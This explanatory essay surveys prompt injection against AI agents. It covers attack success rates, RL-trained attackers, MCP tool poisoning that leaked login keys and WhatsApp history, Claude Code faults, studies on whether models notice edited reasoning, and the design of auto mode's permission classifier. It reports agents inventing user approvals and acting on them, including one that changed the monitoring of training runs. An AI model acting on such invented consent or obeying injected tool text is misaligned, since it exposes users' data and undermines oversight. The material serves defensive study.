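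He and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. An attacker rewarded for every success has no incentive to drop a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both older tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a vendor's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks may therefore describe a few attacks repeated many times.

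PIPETTE measures variety in the method of attack. One language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and the system condenses these descriptions into 32 recurring strategies. A second model then rates from 0 to 1 how fully the known strategies explain a new injection. On top of the usual reward for success, the attacker earns

bonus = success × (1 − coverage)

where success is 1 or 0. A working injection that the known strategies explain at 0.9 earns 0.1, and one that they explain at only 0.2 earns 0.8. Nobody has checked the second model's ratings against human judgement, and the collections differ in size and sampling as well as variety, so repetition is a plausible cause but not a proven one.

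An agent can also have a low hijack count because training has made it too cautious to finish ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before training and 15.46% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's injections. PIPETTE's full training method avoids this by teaching the agent to check, before each tool call, whether the call serves the user's request. The method also scores individual tokens, so the agent gets feedback on where it went wrong as well as on whether the whole task succeeded. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before this training and 64.95% after it.

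He and colleagues then let two search attacks revise their injections about 250 times per case. Although gpt-oss-20b already had an instruction hierarchy, the stronger search hijacked it in 92.5% of the 40 cases before the new training and 10% after it. On Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70% to 5%. Fixed attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B in all 40 cases, so these cases are harder to defend than average.

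These results look far better than those of Nasr and colleagues, but the attackers were much weaker. They used a model with 4 billion parameters instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their prompts contained nothing about PIPETTE. In the MELON test, knowledge of the defence had added 19 points.

Two tests of Meta-SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter version show how much its security depends on the attacker. The stronger of He and colleagues' searches hijacked it in 12.5% of cases. In *PISmith* (2026), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded at the first attempt in 87% of cases, and in 99% after training on more varied data. Some of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since He and colleagues used long agent tasks that small models often fail, whether the instruction comes from the user or the attacker.

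### Rates in system cards

AI companies publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. SecurityWeek reports on an adaptive test of Gemini 2.5 that used the same kind of tree search as He and colleagues. In an email scenario, the attack succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Claude Opus 4.5's results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and over 99% after a hundred. The lower reported figures suggest that some targets fail within a few attempts and others hardly ever fail. A developer therefore cannot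 work out from the one-attempt rate how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

An injection's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, injections against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

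Later models did better. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The 0.41% could be a share of attempts, which would mean an average of 0.8 successes per scenario, or a share of scenarios, which would mean that attacks succeeded in about one scenario in 240. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next system card, notes a further improvement against injections in outside content.

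TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded when typed into the chat, but succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. A low success rate would be much more reassuring if the attackers could revise their texts hundreds of times than if the texts came from a fixed list.

All these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Their rates show the direction of progress but may not apply to the newer models.

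### Whether a low rate is enough

Google treats prompt injection as a risk to manage. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes model training as one layer of defence among several, along with filters, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. The layers are meant to push attackers towards methods that need more resources or are easier to spot. Real attacks also tend to be cruder than laboratory ones, and most of the models that Nakibly and Babo tested ignored all the real attacks from GitHub.

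The opposing view is that a defence isn't a security boundary unless it stops every attack. A parameterised query always keeps a visitor's input out of a database command, and nobody would accept one that failed for 1 input in 250. An average over test attacks also understates the danger, because an attacker who finds one text that works can put it on a thousand pages. Training may also add little work for the attacker. For Meta-SecAlign, it raised the number of queries needed from 14 to 37.

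Which view is right for a particular agent depends mainly on how much harm a single successful attack can do. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts against an agent and 41 (0.41%) succeed. If the worst result is a wrong ticket price in a summary, the operator can correct it, but if each success sends someone's private email to a stranger, the operator can't undo any of them. Falling attack success rates are therefore a good reason to let an agent read more of the web, but a much weaker reason to connect it to an email account while it reads.

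Nasr and colleagues did not test defences in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. They reasoned that injections were certain to fail in most of their scenarios, because text on a page cannot add a step to a finished plan. These designs suit fewer tasks, since the agent cannot change its plan in response to what it reads.

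## What a model can know about its context: two faults in Claude Code

A model can misjudge its context even when nobody is attacking it. It may mistake its own words for the user's, or work from a history with parts missing. Both happened in Claude Code in early 2026, and in both cases nobody could tell what had gone wrong from the conversation on the screen alone.

### An instruction that nobody typed

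In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code in January to open a preview of an article and list its five worst typos or errors. It found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article without fixing them. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" and fixed the errors.

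In a second case, the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, thanking the agent, picking out an $875 fare from Amsterdam to Johannesburg, and promising to check the other routes by hand.

In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added examples from other people. On Reddit, a user showed Claude writing "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to shut down an expensive AI processor, and then claiming that the user had said it. In another transcript, the agent asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

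Dwyer had let Claude Code run commands without asking permission since the previous summer, and many readers replied that it should have had less access. Less access would have limited the damage, but Dwyer rightly treats access as a separate problem. Requiring the user's approval doesn't make an agent safer if the agent can write the approval itself and then mistake it for the user's.

### The harness or the model

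Dwyer blamed the harness. On this account, Claude Code takes some of the model's internal text, such as its reasoning, and sends it back in the next request labeled as a user message. The model would then be reading a genuine user marker correctly when it says "that was your message", because Claude Code put that marker on the wrong text.

The other explanation is that the model writes a sentence in the user's voice inside its own message. The harness correctly stores it as the assistant's, but the model later mistakes it for the user's because it sounds like the user. The role probes described earlier showed that style can outweigh markers, though only in open-weight models.

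A language model can write either side of a conversation, because it first learned to predict all kinds of text. If it writes "Human:" as ordinary text instead of the marker that ends its reply, the serving software may keep generating text. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this happened while Claude Code was monitoring training runs unattended. Some of the "Human:" messages were requests to change the monitoring, and the agent made the changes. The post's examples come from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

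Dwyer blamed the harness mainly because the model sounded so sure. A later glitch weakens this argument. In July 2026, people found that a message that broke off after "see the below —" could make Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 produce strange text, some of it written as if by the user. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) describes several hundred of these replies, including an invented dialogue with "Human" and "Assistant" labels. Whenever Nicholls asked a follow-up question, the model confidently attributed its previous output to Nicholls. The glitch occurred on the ordinary chat website and through Anthropic's API, so Claude Code's handling of messages cannot have caused it.

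An update at the end of Dwyer's April article records similar doubts. Readers had seen the same confusion in other products, including ChatGPT, and it seemed more common when a conversation was close to the model's length limit.

Anthropic's release notes for a June 2026 version of Claude Code list a fix for a fault in which the harness mislabelled messages. Claude Code had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic notices from other programs) as keyboard input. In auto mode, where a classifier replaces most permission prompts, these messages could approve a pending action. The fault Dwyer suspected is similar, except that the mislabelled text would have come from the model's reasoning.

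The two causes can also work together. A reply in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, confirms one bug of each kind. The editor sometimes sent the model a message saying that its last reply had been interrupted and that it should continue, even though the reply was complete. The model also repeated labels from its prompt, such as "Human:", which could look like a real user message because the editor did not escape them. Together the bugs kept the agent in a loop that used up tokens.

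Anthropic does not appear to have answered Dwyer directly. The closest thing to an answer is in its July 2026 release notes, which say that when a background task finishes, the notice to the model now states that no human input has occurred, to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". Because the fix is a sentence for the model to read, the model probably wrote the approvals itself in response to the harness's notice.

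A reader of the LessWrong post described a similar case. Claude Code had asked whether to commit some work. A notice arrived that a background agent had finished, and the next line read "Yes, please commit", followed by a request to change the project's standing instructions. The user stopped the agent and said they had not typed that. The model agreed that the message had only appeared to come from the user and stopped acting on it. Dwyer's agent, when questioned, had said the opposite. A model's answer when challenged is therefore poor evidence of who wrote the text.

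The request that Claude Code sent after the stray sentence appeared would show how the harness labelled it. If the sentence is in a user message, the harness mislabelled it; if it is in an assistant message, the label was correct and the model misread its own words. The server's raw reply to the previous request would show whether the model wrote the sentence. A developer could also send the same context to the model without Claude Code and count how often a user-like message appears with each model version.

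The terminal display cannot replace these records. In the reader's example, the false approval has the same bullet as the harness's notice, while the user's real words have a different symbol. This suggests that the display code did not treat the approval as typed text, but the bullet does not show whether the approval came from the model or the harness.

On the published evidence, the model probably wrote most of these sentences. Dwyer's January case is still unresolved because nobody has published the request. One LessWrong reader worries that a model that invents a user's permission to skip a test no longer has any conflict between obeying the user and cheating. None of the reported cases shows a model inventing permission to get around a rule.

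### Reasoning that disappeared on every turn

The cause of the second fault is known from Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026. It traces a month of complaints to three changes, one of which removed parts of the model's history.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can read why it made an edit or called a tool. The server deletes its saved computation for a conversation after some inactivity, so a user who comes back after a long break has to wait while the server processes the whole conversation again.

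On 26 March, Anthropic tried to shorten that wait. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping all of it. Because of a bug, the clearing stayed on, and every request for the rest of the session included an instruction to the server to keep only the most recent block of reasoning.

Suppose an agent is repairing a program that shows the wrong dates. In its first block of reasoning, it finds that a library mishandles time zones. In the second, it rules out upgrading the library because another part of the program needs the old version. In the third, it decides to convert the dates in the program's own code. The user then leaves the session to go to lunch.

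Under the intended design, the first request after lunch would drop the first two blocks, and the third and all later blocks would be kept. With the bug, the model had only the third block when it wrote the fourth, and only the fourth when it wrote the fifth. The edits and test results were still there, so the model could see that it had converted the dates by hand. But it could no longer see why it had rejected the upgrade, so it might well suggest it again.

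If the user sent a message while the agent was still using tools, that started a new turn, and the agent also lost the reasoning behind the job in progress. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Some also reported reaching their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes this had the same cause, because the history changed on every request and the server could not reuse its saved work.

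Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it, and says that finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments, one internal to Anthropic, made it harder to reproduce. The change that introduced it had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, and on 16 April it added an instruction to be brief that reduced coding quality. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline.

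Anthropic credits users' reports with making it possible to find the problems. It later gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the faulty code and the related repositories, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug. Opus 4.7 was reviewing the source code, however, while a model in the middle of an affected session had only the shortened history.

Missing reasoning would not have looked suspicious there, because developers often remove it on purpose. According to a note alongside *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's documentation describes discarding reasoning between turns. Anthropic's describes doing the same for its Haiku models and older Opus and Sonnet models, but keeping reasoning by default from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. When the note's writer asked Opus 4.8 whether it could see its earlier reasoning, it said it was uncertain. After the writer pushed back, it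 said it could not.

Another LessWrong user found a better test. They asked a Claude Opus model to make up a story in its hidden reasoning, and in the next turn asked it to describe the story. They then had the model redo only the description, then both turns, then only the description again. The first two descriptions resembled each other, and so did the last two. The descriptions changed with the hidden story, so that model could probably still read the story. The test depends on a person rewinding the conversation and comparing versions, which a model inside the conversation can't do because it has only one version.

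### Do models notice edited reasoning?

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model) on hard science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The researchers then altered half of the reasoning texts, gave all of them back to the models and asked whether each one had been changed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

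They used six kinds of edit:

- inserting one irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing everything
- replacing the reasoning with another model's work on the same problem

In early tests without a warning that the reasoning might have been altered, the models did no better than chance. With the warning, they usually did slightly better, but often the difference was not statistically significant. Even when half the reasoning was gone, most results on the science and general-knowledge questions were not significantly above chance.

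Napa and colleagues also told the models how one step had been changed and asked them where the change was. On the general-knowledge questions, every model located a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. They located an inserted irrelevant step much more often, from 42.5% of the time for gpt-oss-120b to 89.5% for Qwen3. A deletion leaves no irrelevant sentence to find, and the remaining argument can still read well.

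The models spotted changes in another model's reasoning about as well as changes in their own, so they seem to have been looking for oddities that any careful reader might notice rather than comparing the text with a memory of what they had written. A model would therefore probably not have noticed the Claude Code fault, although the study did not cover Claude, whose interface did not allow the same experiment.

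### Do models notice text inserted into their turns?

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Prefilling means writing the start of a model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and having the model continue from there. Safety researchers use it to put models into situations that rarely come up naturally. For example, they may write a reply in which the model begins to misbehave and see whether it continues. Such a test is less informative if the model can tell that it did not write the beginning.

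The main experiment used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, because a model might disown a harmful statement simply for being harmful. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,527 questions, each with seven paraphrases, and kept those on which the tested model always made the same choice. They then inserted text arguing for one option, asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, and required it to answer immediately, without reasoning.

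When the inserted text argued against its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged text it had written itself. Wang and colleagues also report a best balanced accuracy of 67.6%, which is the average of the share of inserted texts detected (about 35%) and the share of genuine texts correctly left unflagged (100%). Always giving the same answer would score 50%.

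These figures depend heavily on how the researchers asked. With the most helpful form of questioning they tried, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models in advance increased detection too, but it also led them to disown more of their own text.

A model can also return to its usual choice without saying that anything is wrong. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

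| Where the text was inserted | Noticed, but went along with it | Changed course without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| The reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Noticing inserted reasoning and abandoning it seem to depend on different cues. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to notice it, but had little consistent effect on whether they abandoned it. That depended mainly on whether the text contradicted their usual preference. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that abandons an inserted argument has recognised it as foreign.

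The results were less consistent on longer agent transcripts. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own software work from other models' fairly well but was close to chance on ordinary chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim software work as their own when it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successes. A model's denial that it wrote something may therefore partly reflect how well the work turned out, which is another reason to give little weight to the denial Dwyer received.

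In one case, the test software added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. Opus 4.5 correctly concluded that the text was not its own, but only because of these tags. It mentioned them as a sign, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in 2,772 existing conversations and asked 14 models about them. The best, Opus 4.6, had an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But when the researchers simply asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned a replacement, and they rarely did.

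### Recognising a likely sentence

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked at how such recognition might work. Before each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, p. The entropy of these probabilities measures how unsure the model is:

H = −Σ p ln p

H is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.02 if one of the two has a probability of 99.7%. The median H for Llama-3.1-70B was about 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on general web text. An H of 1.74 is like choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

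Chat replies may be more predictable than web pages, so Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

A model with lower entropy may still be unable to report what it has recognised, so the researchers tested reporting separately. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, but started its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had written those words. They focused on five topics where the model reliably noticed, and on these it gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had.

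As a model reads, it stores values for every token so that it can refer back to them. The researchers replaced the stored values for the user's question with those from a different question, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The text of the answer stayed the same, but the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. They could also do the reverse, making the model deny an answer it had chosen freely. This worked in all eight topics they tried, at least with some timings. Both changes could work even when made just before the model gave its verdict.

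In these tests, the model appears to have compared the answer with what the question would have led it to say. This is a real check, but the model still has no separate record of what it wrote. The stored values are computed from the text of the conversation, so if a harness sends an altered history, the server computes new values from the altered text. A forged sentence that the model would probably have written anyway should therefore pass the check. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that explicit detection fell when the inserted text imitated the model's own replies.

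Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older models, and some of their experiments ran only on Llama-3.1-70B. They did not test agents, whose own words alternate with long tool results.

### Checking facts from inside the context

A model is the best source on what text is in its context. It can quote the museum page's ticket prices, although it may miss something in a very long context. It can even be a better source than the harness's list of messages. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes reminders that apply for only one turn. After that turn, a reminder stays in the list that the harness sends, but the server leaves it out of the model's input.

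A model can often only infer that something is missing. In its change log for Claude Code, Anthropic (2026) lists several recent ways in which the history may shrink:

- Since 30 October, the VS Code and desktop versions summarise conversations of over 200,000 tokens that the user leaves idle, and may continue from the summary.
- Since 4 November, the model's earlier reasoning can disappear when a user resumes certain older conversations.
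- Since 9 November, notices about background commands longer than 1,000 characters show the model only the beginning and the end.

If the harness labels a summary as a summary, the model can infer that details are missing, but not which ones or whether the summary is fair. Until 3 November, Claude Code could also respond to a repeat request to read a file with a short message that the file had not changed. That message is efficient if the model still has the first copy, but useless if a summary has replaced it. The change log doesn't include a reason for removing the message, but the model now gets the file's contents every time.

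The model can check a tool result against another source. If the museum page gives a ticket price of nine euros, the model can also open the booking page. This helps when a page is outdated or deliberately false, but both results arrive through the same harness. Suppose each page is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other. Both would then be wrong only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But if the harness delivers bad text for both pages in 1% of sessions, perhaps from an old cache, the model will get two bad results about 1.25% of the time, and a third page would hardly help.

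Digital signatures have the same limitation. A model could use a tool to verify that a message came from the user's company. If the harness works properly, this would let the model reject text on a web page that is falsely attributed to the company. But the harness delivers the outcome of the check as another tool result, so the check cannot reveal a fault in the harness.

Even an answer to the model's own question may not be what the user wrote. Claude Code lets users and organisations add hooks, small programs that run at set points in a session. Until 9 November, in some cloud sessions, a hook could replace the user's answer before the model read it. The model now reads the original answer. It could not have learned of this change from the conversation, and it would have had to verify any statement in the text that the answer was genuine.

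### Reminders from the harness

A harness sometimes has to send the model new information or reminders during a job. The documentation for Pydantic's agent harness explains that after many tool calls, a model gradually stops following instructions from the start of the job, and recommends repeating them along the way. Other reminders cover changes, such as edits to a file or a shrinking token budget.

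Many harnesses have put such reminders in the user's messages, often inside special tags. A web page can contain text in the same format, so a model that trusts all such text is easy to fool. If the model distrusts the format, though, it may ignore real reminders from its harness.

Anthropic now lets developers add system messages mid-conversation. The model should treat these as coming from the operator (the company or developer running the application) and give them priority over the user's messages. Developers should never put web pages, documents or raw tool output in a system message, because that would give an outsider's text the operator's authority.

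The separate role does not solve the problem on every model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist injections in tool results, and they may ignore a genuine system message directly after a tool result because they mistake it for untrusted text. This matters most for messages that a user types while the agent is working. On most models, a harness can pass these on in a system message that identifies them as the user's. For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic tells developers to put the user's words after the last tool result in the same user message, and to keep the harness's own notices in a separate system message.

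A role therefore indicates how much priority the model should give a text, but not necessarily who wrote it. Developers can also change which role a text gets from one version to the next. On 4 November, Claude Code began putting the text that certain add-ons attach to a prompt in the user's turn instead of a system message.

Anthropic also advises developers to state facts in reminders and let the model decide what to do. For example, "Auto-approve is now on" is better than an order to ignore what the user said. Claude's training leads it to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in a system message, so the content of a message affects how far Claude trusts it.

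This suggests that a model should handle a claim it cannot verify by considering what would happen if the claim were false. If an unconfirmed reminder says to run the tests before publishing, following it wastes a few minutes at worst. But if the unconfirmed message says that the user has approved publication, the agent should check with the user. Dwyer could have answered with one short reply, but an agent will only check if it detects that the approval is doubtful, and Dwyer's agent apparently did not.

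Ordinary code can do some of this checking exactly. For several recent Claude models, the server checks whether the conversation before each block of reasoning has changed since the model wrote that block. If a harness has deleted or reworded an earlier message, all the later reasoning fails the check. This catches edits that the models in Napa and colleagues' study mostly missed, although it cannot show whether the original message was true. It also might not have caught the March fault, in which the server removed the reasoning at Claude Code's request.

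Anthropic's two fixes for false approvals differ in the same way. The July fix adds a notice that no human has said anything, which should make the model less likely to invent an approval, but only if it takes the notice into account. The June fix changed how Claude Code classifies messages from timers and other programs, so that they can no longer approve a pending action, even if the model attributes them to a human.

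## Who approves an action: human prompts and a classifier in Claude Code

A harness cannot reliably detect whether a web page will steer its model, but it controls which of the model's tool calls run. If the museum page leads the model to call the email tool, the harness can hold the call and get a decision before sending the email.

Until August 2026, Claude Code left most of these decisions to the user by default. A second model now makes them in most new sessions, a feature Anthropic calls auto mode.

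### What an approval prompt leaves out

An approval prompt shows the call the model wrote, or a summary of it, but not which text in the context led to it. If the museum agent asks to send an email, the user sees a recipient and a message, and has to work out whether they asked for the email.

Some prompts show even less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that by default, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus give no context when they ask the user to approve an action. GitHub Copilot's agent mode shows a summary that the user can expand.

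Even a complete command may not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs whatever steps the project's Makefile lists under "clean". The user sees the same approval prompt whether those steps delete a folder of build files or the source code and its history.

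*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). One uninformative prompt was about `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs any code the script contains.

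A command's effect can also change after the user approves it. In an example from *Approval Laundering* (2026), the user approves `git commit`, and the agent later issues the same command during a harmless job. Git can run a project's scripts at each commit, so if those scripts have changed since the approval, the command does something new. A filter for dangerous commands would not catch this, because the command itself looks harmless.

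### A tool description that changed after approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting tools to agents, lets each tool supply a description of itself, which the harness puts in the model's context. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker can write instructions in that description, a technique it called tool poisoning.

The first demonstration, in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), used a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained an instruction for the agent to read the user's private login key and pass it to the tool as an extra argument. The code editor Cursor showed a confirmation dialog for the call, but even when expanded, the dialog hid the argument containing the key.

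A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack on an agent connected to WhatsApp and to a server the attacker controlled. The server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it after seeing a harmless description. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description with instructions for the agent to change how it used the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp, without calling the fact tool. The programs that showed users a tool's description at installation did not notify them when it changed.

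The user still had to confirm the WhatsApp message. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like just "Hi". The stolen messages were far to the right on the same line, and Cursor displayed no scroll bar. A user who checked the number or scrolled sideways could have caught the attack, but the dialog gave them little reason to do either.

Invariant Labs recommends that harnesses store a hash of each tool's description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The harness can then prompt the user for approval again when the hash changes. This check is exact and requires no judgment about what the new text means. It fails if the description was already malicious when the user first approved it, or if the code behind the tool changes but the description does not.

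Both gaps matter in practice. Infosecurity Magazine reports on a study by the vendor Ox Security covering July to October 2026. Of the MCP servers the study flagged as suspicious, 22% involved prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. Two-thirds ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else could verify the code.

An attacker may not need a malicious tool. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs got the agent to leak the user's contacts by sending the user a message, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. This took more work than the poisoned tool description. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

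### How often people catch a dangerous command

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. It points out that users don't approve everything, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job.

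The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of the team's colleagues at OpenAI let their agents run every command beginning with "python", a rule that covers almost any program.

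To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

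The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier alone. Both missed the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

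People are probably more careful with their own work than these numbers suggest. The testers were paid to get through a session in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Someone working on their company's database has more reason to read the prompt. The fall to 5% may also partly reflect which testers were still clicking after 50 prompts, since Anthropic does not say it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

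Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to justify changing the default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. The developer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompting, but noted that it still missed 11% of the commands.

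Data from real sessions also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, a model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of jobs they used each mode for.

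### How auto mode decides

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. A detector on Anthropic's servers scans each tool result before the agent sees it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, it still enters the context, but the detector adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

When the agent asks for an action, the harness sorts it into one of three tiers:

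1. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user's own rules permit. While auto mode is on, it ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, including the "python" rule.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo with version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

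The classifier is a language model with fixed instructions and a list of things to block, such as sending private data to outsiders or deleting shared resources. A company can add its own rules and name the systems it trusts. In the first stage, the model writes a single token, yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model gets the same input in a second stage but can reason before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower second check.

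If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent gets the reason as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the museum case, the user asked for a summary of a page. If the detector missed the forwarding request and the agent tried to obey it, the email call would go to the classifier in the third tier. The classifier would compare the user's request with a call that sends private mail to a stranger, and should block the call. The agent could then finish the summary.

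Anthropic has changed several parts of this system since March. According to its current documentation, the default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, and auto mode is the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In many sessions, the server reviews actions as part of the agent's own requests, and Claude Code refuses any action for which the server returns no verdict. When an unattended run reaches the limit on blocks, Claude Code no longer ends the run, but still blocks the action and lets the agent continue.

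### What the classifier does not read

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes tool results and the agent's prose from the transcript before sending it. Text on a web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly. Instructions on the page would have to influence the agent first, and the classifier would then have to approve the resulting call without having seen the page.

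Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could persuade the classifier to allow an action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it. This would also have hidden the approval that Claude apparently invented in Dwyer's case, provided the harness stored that text as the agent's. If a harness labels such text as the user's, as Claude Code did with messages from scheduled tasks until June, the classifier treats it as real consent.

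Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a test of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised, when the prose and tool results were included. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where the details of an action came from. Suppose the user asks the museum agent to email the summary to the education officer, whose address is on the page. The classifier receives the request and an address the user never typed. It can't determine whether the agent copied the address from the staff list, took it from an injected sentence or made it up. The harness has the page and could search it for the address, but finding it there would not show whether it belonged to the education officer.

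Some of the current rules address this kind of gap. The classifier blocks a command that deletes everything in a folder if the folder's name is given by a variable whose value the classifier cannot see. The agent can try again with the full path written out. Before commands that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code now checks the project itself and gives the classifier details of what the user might lose.

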